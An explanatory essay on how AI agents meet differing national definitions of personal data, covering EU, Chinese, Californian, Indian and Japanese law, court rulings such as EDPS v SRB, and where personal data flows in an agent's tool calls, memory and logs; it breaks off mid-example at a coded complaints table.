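# How AI agents should handle personal data when countries define it differently

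## What personal data law covers and where an agent meets it

Personal data law sets rules for organisations that hold information about people. Most countries have at least one such law, but they disagree about which information to protect and which to protect most. China, for example, treats a bank account number as sensitive. Its main privacy statute gives "financial accounts" as an example of sensitive information, in DigiChina's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps financial account information on its list, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025). The European Union treats the number as ordinary personal data because its list of sensitive categories, which includes health and religion, does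 not include bank details. In the United States, the rules depend on who holds the number. A bank has to follow the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal statute for financial institutions, while a florist that keeps the same number to pay refunds is instead subject to general consumer-protection law and any relevant state laws.

An AI agent can encounter all three answers in one task. An agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching, calling software tools or sending messages. It may read the number in an email from Lyon, look up the payee in a database in Ohio and send both to a payment service in Shenzhen. Whoever builds or runs the agent has to know what the law in each place protects and where the data goes during the task.

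### The basic terms

Personal data is information that a given law protects because it relates to an identifiable person. Chinese and most American statutes call it "personal information". A person is identifiable if someone could single them out from the data, alone or combined with other data, by means that someone might realistically use. This can cover a very wide range of information, even a sentence with no name or number in it, such as "The cellist in our Ghent office is off sick again". Anyone who works there could tell whom it is about, and so could a stranger who looked at the staff page.

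Sensitive data is personal data that a given law puts under stricter rules. The cellist's absence is probably sensitive data too, since it concerns health.

Two roles recur in these statutes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines the controller as the organisation or person that "determines the purposes and means of the processing". The controller is responsible for the result, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. Some English versions of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) use "processor" differently. As Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC* explains, the PIPL's "personal information processor" resembles a controller, while its "entrusted party" resembles a processor. DigiChina's translation uses "handler" instead. An engineer who reads "processor" in a summary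 of Chinese law and assumes the EU meaning will assign the lighter duties to the party that has the heavier ones.

The agent holds neither role. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, treats agents as a means of processing data, like any other office system, and leaves responsibility with the organisation that chose to use them (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026).

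Two more terms describe data after someone has tried to hide whom it concerns. Suppose a clinic replaces "Marta Ruiz" with "Client 4471" and keeps a separate table that links codes to names. The result is pseudonymised data. Under the GDPR's definition, quoted in Korff (2025), nobody can attribute such data to Marta without additional information, which Korff notes is usually called the key. Anonymous data is data from which nobody can realistically identify a person. It falls outside the GDPR, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises that pseudonymised data is still personal. The PIPL has a similar pair, de-identification and anonymization, and its definition of anonymization requires that the information be "impossible to restore". Under China's 2025 standard, Morgan Lewis reports, sensitive information needs only the ordinary level of protection after de-identification, but the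 law still covers it.

The EU's definition of personal data is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition, under which data that could identify someone would not always count as personal. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks on a final text have to wait until the European Parliament settles its position.

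### What changes once data is personal

Under both the GDPR and the PIPL, an organisation needs a legal ground to process personal data, such as consent or necessity for a contract with the person. The GDPR also accepts a controller's "legitimate interests" where the person's own interests do not outweigh them. The AEPD relies on that ground for the security processing that an agent's software needs, provided the processing is necessary and proportionate. Article 13 of the PIPL has no general legitimate-interests ground. It starts from consent and then allows specific exceptions, such as managing staff under lawful labour rules, statutory duties and emergencies. A company that relies on legitimate interests to keep a log in Spain therefore needs another ground to keep one in China.

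The next principle is minimisation, which means collecting and using no more personal data than the task needs. In an example from the AEPD, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, and so process every other guest's data, or ask the organiser about that one employee. Both would answer the question, but only the second respects minimisation. Which one the agent chooses depends on the task's design and the agent's instructions.

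People also gain the right to request a copy of their data, corrections to it and, in many circumstances, its erasure. Article 47 of the PIPL also requires the organisation to delete data without being asked once it has achieved its purpose or no longer needs the data for it. An organisation can do these things only if it keeps track of its copies.

Personal data law also limits cross-border transfer, which can mean sending personal data to another country or letting someone there read it. Under the PIPL, an exporter generally needs an official security assessment, a certification or a standard contract with the recipient. It must also tell the person whose data it is who the recipient is, and obtain their separate consent. The GDPR has its own conditions.

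Sensitive data brings further duties. The GDPR prohibits its use unless a specific exception applies. The PIPL requires separate consent and an impact assessment in advance. Fines for grave violations of the PIPL can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. No federal statute in the United States imposes all of these duties for personal data in general, but Congress and the states have imposed some of them for particular holders and kinds of data.

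### Four ways of drawing the line

Legislators mark out protected data in four main ways, and many statutes combine two or more of them.

The broadest definition is an open test of identifiability. Article 4(1) of the GDPR covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", without limiting it to a fixed list of data types, so it covers the cellist. Under this test, a sentence that identified no one when it was written can become personal data later, for example when a staff page goes online that lets readers work out who the sentence describes.

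Article 9 of the GDPR instead defines sensitive data with a closed list. Personal data not on the list gets ordinary protection, however much harm a leak would cause. A bank account number therefore gets less protection in the EU than membership of a political party, even though most thieves would find the account number more useful.

The PIPL defines sensitive data by likely harm. Article 28 covers information whose leak or misuse may easily injure a person's dignity or gravely endanger their safety or property, and the categories it names are examples. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) contrasts this "risk of harm" test with a closed list, and welcomes the 2025 standard for narrowing the definition. The standard no longer lists identity card numbers and transaction records, but Morgan Lewis points out that either still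 counts as sensitive if its exposure, alone or combined with other data, would probably cause the harms in Article 28. The standard is also a recommendation, and local regulators may interpret it differently.

American federal law mostly ties protection to the holder or the sector, as the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does with financial institutions.

These are very different problems for software. A program can compare a text with a closed list, though it still needs some judgement to see that "off sick again" is about health. To apply the open test, it needs some idea of what else a reader could look up. The harm test depends on what could happen if the data got out, which the program must judge more from knowledge of the world than from the text. The holder rule depends on what sort of business is running the program, which the text usually doesn't state.

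### One agent run, place by place

The AEPD's example of an agent is one that arranges business travel. It finds a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, buys tickets and forwards the documents. Suppose a company in Madrid runs such an agent, and an employee called Lucía writes to it: "Book my Shanghai trip for the supplier meeting. I need a step-free hotel because of my knee operation, and any deposit should come back to my usual account."

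| Place | What happens to personal data there | In Lucía's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent reads it and sends it to the language model, often on another company's servers | The trip, the operation, a mention of her account |
| Retrieved files | The agent copies passages or whole files into the text that the model works on | Her passport and account numbers; the names of everyone at the meeting |
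| Tool calls | The agent sends data to outside services and reads their replies | Her name, passport number, dates and access needs, to a hotel |
| Messages to other agents | The agent forwards some or all of what it has gathered | Her account number and booking, to a payments agent |
| Memory | The agent writes down facts that outlast the run | "Needs step-free rooms" |
| Logs | The system keeps a record of each step | Copies of most of the above |
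| Final answer | The agent sends the result to the user | Her itinerary |

Lucía expects to see only the last row. For a chatbot that only answered questions, a filter on the final answer could provide most of the privacy protection. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) argue in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that this single checkpoint no longer exists because data now also leaves through the intermediate steps. They cite a benchmark of multi-agent systems in which internal channels raised total exposure well above that from the final outputs alone.

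If another company hosts the model, the first disclosure happens when that company receives the prompt mentioning Lucía's operation, before the agent has started the task. Under the AEPD's analysis, a service that receives personal data to carry out the controller's task is normally a processor, and the controller must tell people that the service receives their data.

Retrieval also exposes the agent to data about people who never wrote to it. Lucía's meeting invitation, for example, names colleagues and the supplier's staff. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that ordinary files, unlike databases, usually carry no access rules, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. Even a search that returns no records can disclose something, because a query for one employee's medical leave reveals what the agent was looking for. Many systems also store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that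 represent the meaning of a passage, and attackers can sometimes turn these back into text. An index of embeddings is therefore, for practical purposes, a copy of the documents, and its owner would be unwise to treat it as anonymous.

A tool call is a request containing data that the agent sends to another program or service. The AEPD describes such calls as "de facto partial outputs" and warns that neither the user nor the controller may notice them. A request for today's exchange rate contains no personal data, and if nothing links it to Lucía, the service that answers has no role under data protection law. The hotel, however, receives her details for its own business, so it is probably a controller in its own right, as the AEPD concludes about a car rental agency that shares an employee's billing data. It will also handle her details inside China, where the PIPL applies. If the payments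 agent then gives the hotel her account number for the refund, the hotel will hold two items that are sensitive in China: the reason for the step-free room, which was also sensitive in Madrid, and the account number, which was not.

The message to the payments agent is easy to overlook because it may never leave the company. That agent needs only an account number and an amount. If the travel agent forwards the whole conversation, which is the simplest thing to program, the payments agent also receives the details of the knee operation. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe a subtler failure, in which messages that are harmless separately disclose personal information once an agent combines them.

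A language model has no memory by itself, so developers add a store from which the agent can recall facts in later sessions. A note such as "Needs step-free rooms" is useful there, but it is also a lasting record about somebody's health. If memory isn't separated by user and task, the note could appear in a colleague's session. Logs exist so that people can check what the system did, which is why the AEPD counts them as a safeguard. It also warns that when one model serves many tasks, its logs gather personal data from all of them in one place. An erasure request from Lucía has to cover both memory and logs, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in the work they surveyed that yet meets the duty to delete what an agent has written to memory.

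### Why a database is easier

A payroll database also holds account numbers, but in a labeled column. Before the system goes live, someone can classify that column as personal data and decide which staff may read it and which bank receives it. Those decisions then apply to every row.

Lucía's agent works with free text. Her operation came up in half a sentence about hotels, with no "health" field to flag it. The recipients of her data are not fixed in advance either, since the agent may pick a hotel from a search it ran a few seconds earlier. National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a fundamental mismatch between such agents and data protection law. It gives the example of an agent that crawls the web towards a broad goal and chooses its own route. The article argues that the controller cannot know beforehand whether the agent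 will take in personal data, so any purpose declared in advance risks being a fiction, and strict minimisation is no longer feasible.

The AEPD is less pessimistic. It compares the AI travel agent with an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job, and finds that the basic legal analysis is the same for all three. It attributes unpredictable behaviour to inadequate control of the system, not to anything inherent in agents. This seems right for a task like Lucía's, since an office assistant also reads free text and chooses hotels without anyone concluding that the law cannot apply. The opinion piece's argument is stronger for the open-ended crawler, because even a careful operator could not list its sources in advance.

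Documenting data flows remains difficult in both cases. The AEPD expects controllers to record these flows and identify every third party in them, but no one can do this completely for an agent that is free to contact any service it finds. If the operator restricts the agent to services already vetted, the possible recipients are known, but the content of the messages is not. Otherwise, software has to examine each call just before it goes out and determine what personal data it contains, who will receive it and in which country.

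## Working out which countries' laws apply

Whether a message contains personal data depends on whose definition applies, so the first step is to identify which laws cover each record, meaning each item of information about a person that the agent reads, keeps or sends. Every statute has a scope clause that sets when it applies, and these clauses depend on different facts. The GDPR's scope depends mainly on where the organisation operates and whom it serves. In China, where the data is handled matters a great deal, and California's statute depends on where the person lives.

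### The triggers in four statutes

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies in two main cases. The first is when personal data is processed "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019), which set out the shared view of the EU's national regulators, accept that a single employee can be enough to count as an establishment if that person works there with sufficient stability. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough. If there is an establishment and the processing is connected to its activities, the GDPR applies wherever the computers and the people are. In one of the Board's examples, it protects all the customers of a French company whose car-sharing app is only for people in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

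Under the second trigger, organisations with no establishment in the EU come under the GDPR if they offer goods or services to people in the Eu or monitor those people's behaviour there. The offer has to be intentional. A Turkish website that sells photo albums in several EU languages, accepts euros and delivers only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries meets this test. A bank that operates only in Taiwan does not, even if some of its customers are German citizens.

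Monitoring does not require proof that an organisation intended to target the EU, but the Board does expect the organisation to have a purpose for the data, such as profiling. An agent that studies a user's habits to predict what they will want next would probably count as monitoring, while one that simply answers a message from someone in the EU probably would not. The Board also says that Article 3 applies to particular processing activities, not to a company as a whole, so a record that was outside the GDPR can come under it when the agent starts using it for something new.

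China's PIPL applies to the handling of personal data in China, whoever the data is about. The English wording of Article 3 in Conflict of Laws' *Extraterritorial Application of Chinese Personal Information Protection Law* could be read as limiting this rule to data about people in China, but the Chinese text, which DigiChina prints below its translation, has no such limit. The PIPL also applies to handling abroad if the data concerns people in China and the purpose is to provide them with products or services, or to analyse or evaluate their behaviour. A foreign company in that position must set up an office or appoint a representative in China and report the contact details to the authorities.

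The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects California residents, including employees and business contacts. It binds only for-profit businesses that do business in California and meet one of three thresholds. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists these as annual revenue of at least $26.625 million; buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 residents or households; or earning at least half of revenue from selling or sharing residents' data. "Sharing" here means passing data on for targeted advertising. A small company whose agent has 200,000 Californian users may therefore fall outside the Act if it never buys, sells or shares their data.

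India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to digital personal data handled in India, or handled abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. Its scope clause, reproduced in ApniLaw's *Section 3*, does not list monitoring people as a separate ground for applying the Act, and it excludes data that people have made public about themselves. The main duties for organisations begin on 13 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *FAQs on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules*. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the board set up under the Act still had no members in mid-November 2026. An agent built now should include India's Act and record when its main duties begin.

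These triggers operate independently, so several laws can cover the same record. Suppose a company in Lyon sells language lessons through a tutoring agent, advertises them to students in China and does enough business in California to meet the revenue threshold. One of its students is a California resident spending a term in Shanghai. The GDPR covers her lesson record because the company is in Lyon, the PIPL because the company serves people in China, and the CCPA because she is still a California resident.

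### What the signals prove

An agent rarely knows these facts directly. It has signals, most of which developers collected for some other reason, such as billing.

| Signal | What it helps to show | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | Which market the operator meant to serve, relevant to the GDPR, the PIPL and India's Act | Where the person is or lives now |
| Billing address | Probable home, relevant to the CCPA | Where the person is now; the address may be an employer's |
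| IP address | Probable current location, relevant to the GDPR's second trigger, the PIPL and India's Act | Residence, or any intention to serve that country; a VPN can make the location wrong |
| Language of the message | A language the person can write | Location, residence or nationality |
| Phone prefix | The country that issued the number | Where the person is or lives now |
| Stated residence | Residence, relevant to the CCPA | Current location, or whether the business meets California's thresholds |
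| Place of the server | Handling in China or India, which can trigger the law there | That the GDPR applies, if the server is in the EU; where the person is |

The European Data Protection Board counts languages, currencies and phone numbers only as evidence of what a company intends. It considers the languages a company sells in and the numbers it gives customers to call, not the customer's own language. Language models make this distinction harder to draw, because a model can usually answer in German whether or not its operator meant to sell anything in Germany. On the Board's reasoning, that ability should count for little unless something else, such as prices in euros, also suggests that the operator meant to sell there.

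The most useful facts are often missing from the conversation. The operator knows where it has offices, which markets it advertises in, how large it is and where its suppliers run their servers. It can write these facts down before the agent handles its first message, and they will settle which laws apply in more cases than guessing from IP addresses will.

The signals also describe the user, who may not be the person in the record. When Lucía's travel agent reads her meeting invitation, her account doesn't show where the supplier's staff are. This hardly matters for her employer in Madrid, because the GDPR covers its records about them anyway. An American company with the same invitation would need other evidence of where the staff are.

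### Two cases where the signals mislead

Ms Lin lives in Valencia and uses a Spanish electricity company's agent to dispute a bill. She writes in Chinese, and her phone number has China's prefix, +86. The GDPR applies because the company is established in Spain, and her nationality is irrelevant. The PIPL does not apply, since she is not in China and nobody is handling her data there. A program that picks the law from language and phone number would wrongly choose the PIPL.

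However, wrongly guessing that the PIPL applies could lead to it applying in part. If the program also sends Chinese text to a model hosted in China, the PIPL applies to the handling there, and the company has made an unnecessary cross-border transfer. The program can still use her language to choose software that recognises Chinese names and phone numbers, but it shouldn't use it to decide which country's law applies.

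The second case is Daniel, a Sacramento resident on holiday in Munich who asks his phone's assistant for the news. His IP address is German. If an American company offers the assistant only to the American market, the GDPR does not apply to it, because the European Data Protection Board reached that conclusion about an American tourist using an American news app in Europe. California's privacy law, the CCPA, still covers him. K&L Gates' *Frequently Asked Questions About the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018) explains that the CCPA takes its definition of a resident from the state's tax rules. Under that definition, someone whose permanent home is in California remains a resident during a temporary absence, and a German on holiday in Sacramento does not become a resident.

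The answer changes if Daniel's assistant is a city guide. The Board considered an American start-up whose map app covers Paris and Rome and uses tourists' locations to advertise restaurants to them. The GDPR applies to that company on two separate grounds, offering a service to people in the EU and monitoring them. Daniel's IP address would be the same with either kind of assistant, so the software needs information about the service's purpose to distinguish the two cases. If the assistant books him a table in Munich, the GDPR covers the restaurant's handling of his details, whether or not it applies to the assistant.

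According to the Board, an American employer with no establishment in the EU is not offering its staff a service in the sense of Article 3 when it reimburses them for hotels in France. A travel agent like Lucía's, run from Ohio for American staff, could therefore handle expenses from Paris without the GDPR applying on that ground.

### Who answers for the agent's choice

The organisation that deploys an agent is also responsible for which law the agent applies. The AEPD expects the organisation to decide which services the agent may access and to check their terms. Where the effect on people could be serious, the organisation should gather evidence through tests instead of relying on paperwork. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor among the threats that agents pose.

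China's statute leads to a similar conclusion. In DigiChina's translation, a handler is an organisation or individual that "autonomously" decides the purposes and methods of handling. Software is neither an organisation nor an individual, so an AI agent is not a handler even if it acts autonomously. Article 69 requires a handler whose activities harm someone to pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. A company whose agent picked the wrong country's law would presumably have to show what care it took to prevent that.

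The company that hosts the model or supplies the whole agent, usually as a processor, may be subject to yet another country's law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 model providers from five countries, including three from China and one from France. Hiring a processor in the EU does not by itself bring a foreign operator under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a Mexican retailer that serves only Mexico but uses a Spanish processor. The retailer stays outside the regulation, but the processor must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, including those on security and transfers. In California, too, the business must answer people's requests, while a service provider may turn them away, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*.

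A provider that uses prompts for its own purposes, such as training its next model, is a controller for that use because it decides the purpose. The AEPD accepts that this can be lawful but expects the deploying organisation to watch for it. It also warns that an agent could accept terms or give consent in a user's name, perhaps to access a news site, and so tie the user to a company they have never heard of. It wants any consent that an agent gives automatically to be subject to some control.

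These laws generally don't cover private users who handle data for personal or household purposes. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts a natural person's "purely personal or household activity", which its recitals describe as activity with no connection to professional or commercial work. Article 72 of the PIPL exempts individuals handling data for personal or family affairs, and section 3 of India's Act exempts processing for personal or domestic purposes. California's CCPA doesn't need such an exemption because it applies to businesses.

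If Lucía uses her own agent to plan a dinner and it stores a friend's allergy, she is probably exempt from the GDPR. She would lose the exemption if she also used it to manage clients for a translation sideline. The company hosting her agent cannot rely on the exemption, because the GDPR's recitals state that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities. The AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance on agents, but noted that such use may still raise compliance questions.

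### Carrying a set of possible laws

When the facts are uncertain, the agent should keep a set of possible laws with the record instead of picking the most likely one. The operator's offices, markets, size and suppliers limit the set from the start. For Ms Lin's electricity company, the set might contain only the GDPR. For the tutoring company in Lyon, it would start with three laws, and the agent would remove one only when a fact showed that the conditions for applying it weren't met. Evidence that one law applies isn't a reason to remove another, since both may apply.

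Each entry should state the trigger, the evidence for it and the date the law takes effect. The agent has to check the set again before it uses the record for a new purpose or sends it to someone new, because a new recipient may make another country's law apply. It can also ask the user where they live, but the answer is more personal data, so it should ask only if the answer would change what it does.

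Applying too many countries' laws makes the agent slow and irritating. For example, Article 23 of the PIPL requires separate consent before one handler gives data to another. An agent that wrongly applied the PIPL to every message in Chinese would stop to ask Ms Lin for permission at steps where the GDPR might not require it. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Applying more laws also makes it more likely that two of them will conflict.

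An agent that applies too few countries' laws can leave people without protections they are legally owed. Suppose an agent serves 200,000 people and drops any law it considers less than 5% likely to apply. Even if its estimates are accurate, it could wrongly drop a given law for almost 10,000 of them. The operator may then have processed their data without a lawful ground, or have no representative in a country that requires one. In serious cases under the PIPL, the authorities can fine the business, suspend it, and fine each manager directly responsible up to 1 million yuan.

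The operator can also correct one of the two errors more easily than the other. It can withdraw an unnecessary consent request, but it can't reliably remove a passport number from a hotel's booking system. The agent should therefore apply every law still in the set before it sends data outside the organisation. The operator can reasonably accept a narrower set for steps the agent can undo, such as sorting messages into folders.

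## Deciding whether information identifies a person

Once an operator knows which laws might cover a record, it has to decide whether the record is personal data under each of them. A full name with an address is easy to classify. Records without names are harder, such as a line in a server log, an answer to a survey, or a customer file with codes in place of names. The EU's courts have ruled on several such records, and whether one is personal data now depends on who holds it and what that holder could find out.

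### The test in the GDPR

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information can identify someone directly or indirectly. The article's examples are a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, and details specific to someone's physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. Anything else that points to one person also counts, so software that searches only for these examples does not apply the definition.

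Recital 26 explains how to judge whether someone is identifiable. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles.) The judgement must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, by the controller or by anyone else. This likelihood depends on objective factors, including cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing and how it is developing. A company's assurance that it has no interest in anyone's name is therefore not enough to show that people are unidentifiable. Data that doesn't make anyone identifiable now can also do so later if identifying people becomes cheaper.

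In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, repeated that a means of identifying someone does not count if the real risk of identification is insignificant. The risk is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so is impossible in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

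Recital 26 mentions the controller and "another person" but leaves unclear whose abilities matter when one organisation holds a record and a different one holds the information that would link it to a name. Two judgments, nine years apart, deal with that situation.

### Breyer and the website logs

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to how German federal websites logged their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that the internet provider changes them from time to time. A website's operator can't tell from such an address who is visiting, but the internet provider can, by checking which subscriber had it at that moment.

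In 2016 the CJEU ruled that a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website's operator even if the operator does not itself hold all the information needed to identify the visitor. The operator lacked the subscriber's name but had a legal way to get it. After a cyberattack, for example, it could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the internet provider.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling goes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, later argued that the mere existence of a legal way to identify a person makes that person identifiable. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, replies that the Court first asked whether combining the two sets of information was a means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, and excluded cases where the law forbids it or the effort is disproportionate.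 ICLE's reading is closer to the Court's later account, which keeps the exception for cases where the risk of identification is insignificant.

An agent's operator gains little from winning this argument. If the operator's logs hold the IP addresses of users in the EU, it is in much the same position as those websites wherever a similar legal route exists, so it should expect the logs to count as personal data even if the agent never asks for a name.

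### The coded comments in EDPS v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular Español in June 2017 and wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see who had written them. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments to Deloitte, the consultancy whose valuation they discussed. Deloitte received the codes, but only the SRB could link them to people.

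The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. After five complaints, the EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to tell people who would receive their data. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, since Deloitte could not tell who had written them. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed. The case fell under the regulation that binds EU institutions, not the GDPR, but the CJEU interprets the definition of personal data the same way in both.

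On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment. It first held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. For agents this covers a lot of text, since complaints, reviews and survey answers all relate to their writers. An agent still has to decide whether anyone could identify the writer.

For the SRB that was easy. It had the key, so the comments were still personal data on its side.

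The Court said the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if two conditions were met. Deloitte had to be unable to undo the protective measures while it was handling the comments, and the measures had to actually prevent it from identifying the writers, including by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court never decided whether Deloitte's situation met these conditions, so *CJEU Clarifies Concepts of Personal and Pseudonomysed Data* (Van Overstraeten, Fraeyman and colleagues, 2025) overstates the ruling when it reports that the Court concluded the comments were not personal data for Deloitte. A company that relies on the ruling still has to show that it meets both conditions.

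The Court could leave Deloitte's position open because the duty to inform did not depend on it. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, and people need to know the likely recipients to decide whether to hand over their data. The Court therefore judged identifiability at the moment of collection and from the SRB's point of view. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* correctly concludes that the judgment helps recipients, while the original controller keeps all its duties for the disclosure. The Court sent the SRB's separate argument about its right to good administration back to the General Court.

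The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which had joined the case on the EDPS's side, feared that companies would code data to take it outside data protection law and then share or publish it freely. The Court answered that if a recipient passes the data on and it cannot be ruled out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and for everything the next recipient does with it. The Court relied on an earlier case about vehicle data, in which data that identified nobody by itself became personal for the traders who could link it to a person and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplied it.

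Under what lawyers call the relative approach, the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that adopt this approach, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version is to replace guidance from 2014. If an agent's operator labels a file "anonymous", the label therefore has to name the holder for whom that is true, because it may not be true for the next holder who receives a copy.

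### The dispute over a new definition

In November 2025, about eleven weeks after the judgment, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition that would write the relative approach into Article 4(1). The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) reproduces the wording. Information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because someone else could identify the person, or "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" had the means to do so. A new Article 41a would also let the Commission adopt detailed rules on when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations.

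Most of this restates the judgment, but the part about subsequent recipients is hard to reconcile with it. The Court had just held that a transfer to someone who can identify people is a transfer of personal data.

The regulators (the EDPB and EDPS) objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. In the accompanying press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they urged legislators to reject the new definition, which in their view went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed Article 41a because it would let the Commission decide how far the law reaches. In the opinion, they asked for a definition that states what personal data is "instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that people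 are now often identified by inference and by linking datasets, which a test centred on one controller would tend to miss.

ICLE makes the fullest case for the change. It argues that the law should not impose every duty on an organisation that cannot tell whom its data concerns. It cites the Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, who said in the SRB case that doing so would be disproportionate. Some duties cannot be performed without knowing who the person is. ICLE also expects a relative definition to reward companies that design their systems not to identify people. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) adds that case law alone will not keep the test stable.

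ICLE points out that when data passes along a chain of companies, a later recipient can nearly always identify people. If that made the data personal for everyone earlier in the chain, the relative approach would be meaningless. ICLE reads the word "merely" as leaving a controller responsible when it designs a data flow for recipients who can identify people, but admits that the drafting could be clearer. However, the Court's rule is narrower than the one ICLE criticizes. It makes the data personal for the transfer and what follows, but not for everything the sender did with the file beforehand.

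ICLE reports two more criticisms of the proposed test: the legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon warns that it could "reward willful blindness", and the campaign group noyb objects that neither regulators nor individuals can tell whether data is personal without seeing inside the company's systems. ICLE answers that the test already covers means of identification a company ought to know about, and that outsiders have the same difficulty under the present law. Both answers are fair, but if the definition depended more on each company's abilities, more disputes would have to be settled with evidence that only the company has. With an agent, that evidence would include which tools it could call on a particular day.

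The member states opposed the new definition early, and a compromise text of 20 February 2026 removed it, to the dismay of the D9+ business federations (2026), which represent companies in 11 member states. The Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, agreed its position on 21 October and kept the existing definition. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council still wants new rules on pseudonymisation to make AI training easier, with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB so that everyone applies the techniques consistently. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole.

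The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading its work, said in July that the reform should not amend the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). A first draft report followed that month. Rudl expects the Parliament to agree on a position in February 2027, which would let talks on a final text begin. The present definition will probably survive, since the Council and one of the Parliament's lead negotiators both want to keep it. Until the institutions agree on a change, operators have to work with Recital 26 and the SRB judgment.

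### China, Japan and India

Article 4 of China's PIPL begins its definition of personal information with almost the same words as the GDPR. The definition covers all kinds of information related to identified or identifiable people, recorded electronically or otherwise, and excludes anonymised information.

Article 73 defines de-identification as handling data so that it cannot identify a particular person without additional information. Anonymisation must make it impossible to identify anyone or restore the data. As long as a key exists, a file that replaces names with codes is therefore only de-identified. To anonymise it, a company would have to destroy the key and remove or alter anything in the remaining columns that could identify someone.

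Article 73's definition of anonymisation does not mention cost, time or reasonable likelihood, and it does not specify who must be unable to restore the data. A Chinese regulator might accept that a recipient without the key holds anonymous data, but the wording does not guarantee this. An operator that applies the SRB judgment's reasoning to a file in Shanghai therefore takes a risk that it would not take in Brussels.

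Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information combines a general test with a list. Information about a living person is personal if it identifies them, either alone or when easily matched with other information. It is also personal if it contains an "individual identification code". The government specifies these codes, which include passport numbers, driving licence numbers and computer data derived from a fingerprint or face. A passport number by itself is therefore personal information in Japan, even if the company holding it cannot find out whose it is. A customer code that a shop invents is not on the list, so the general test applies to it.

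India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act defines personal data as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". It has no counterpart to Recital 26 and does not define anonymous or pseudonymised data. The Act's enforcement board still has no members, so an operator has no rulings to follow and would be wise to treat coded data as personal.

### One coded file, three holders

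Suppose a garden-supplies company in Antwerp has a file of 8,000 complaints. It replaces each customer's name and address with a code and keeps the key in a separate system. Three of the rows read as follows.

| Code | Town | Order | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2093 | Kasterlee | Fertiliser | Came too late for the pumpkin weigh-off. Second place again. |
| 3127 | Antwerp | Gloves | Wrong size. |
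| 5310 | Mol | Beehive | No lid, and I'm giving my talk at the library on Tuesday. |

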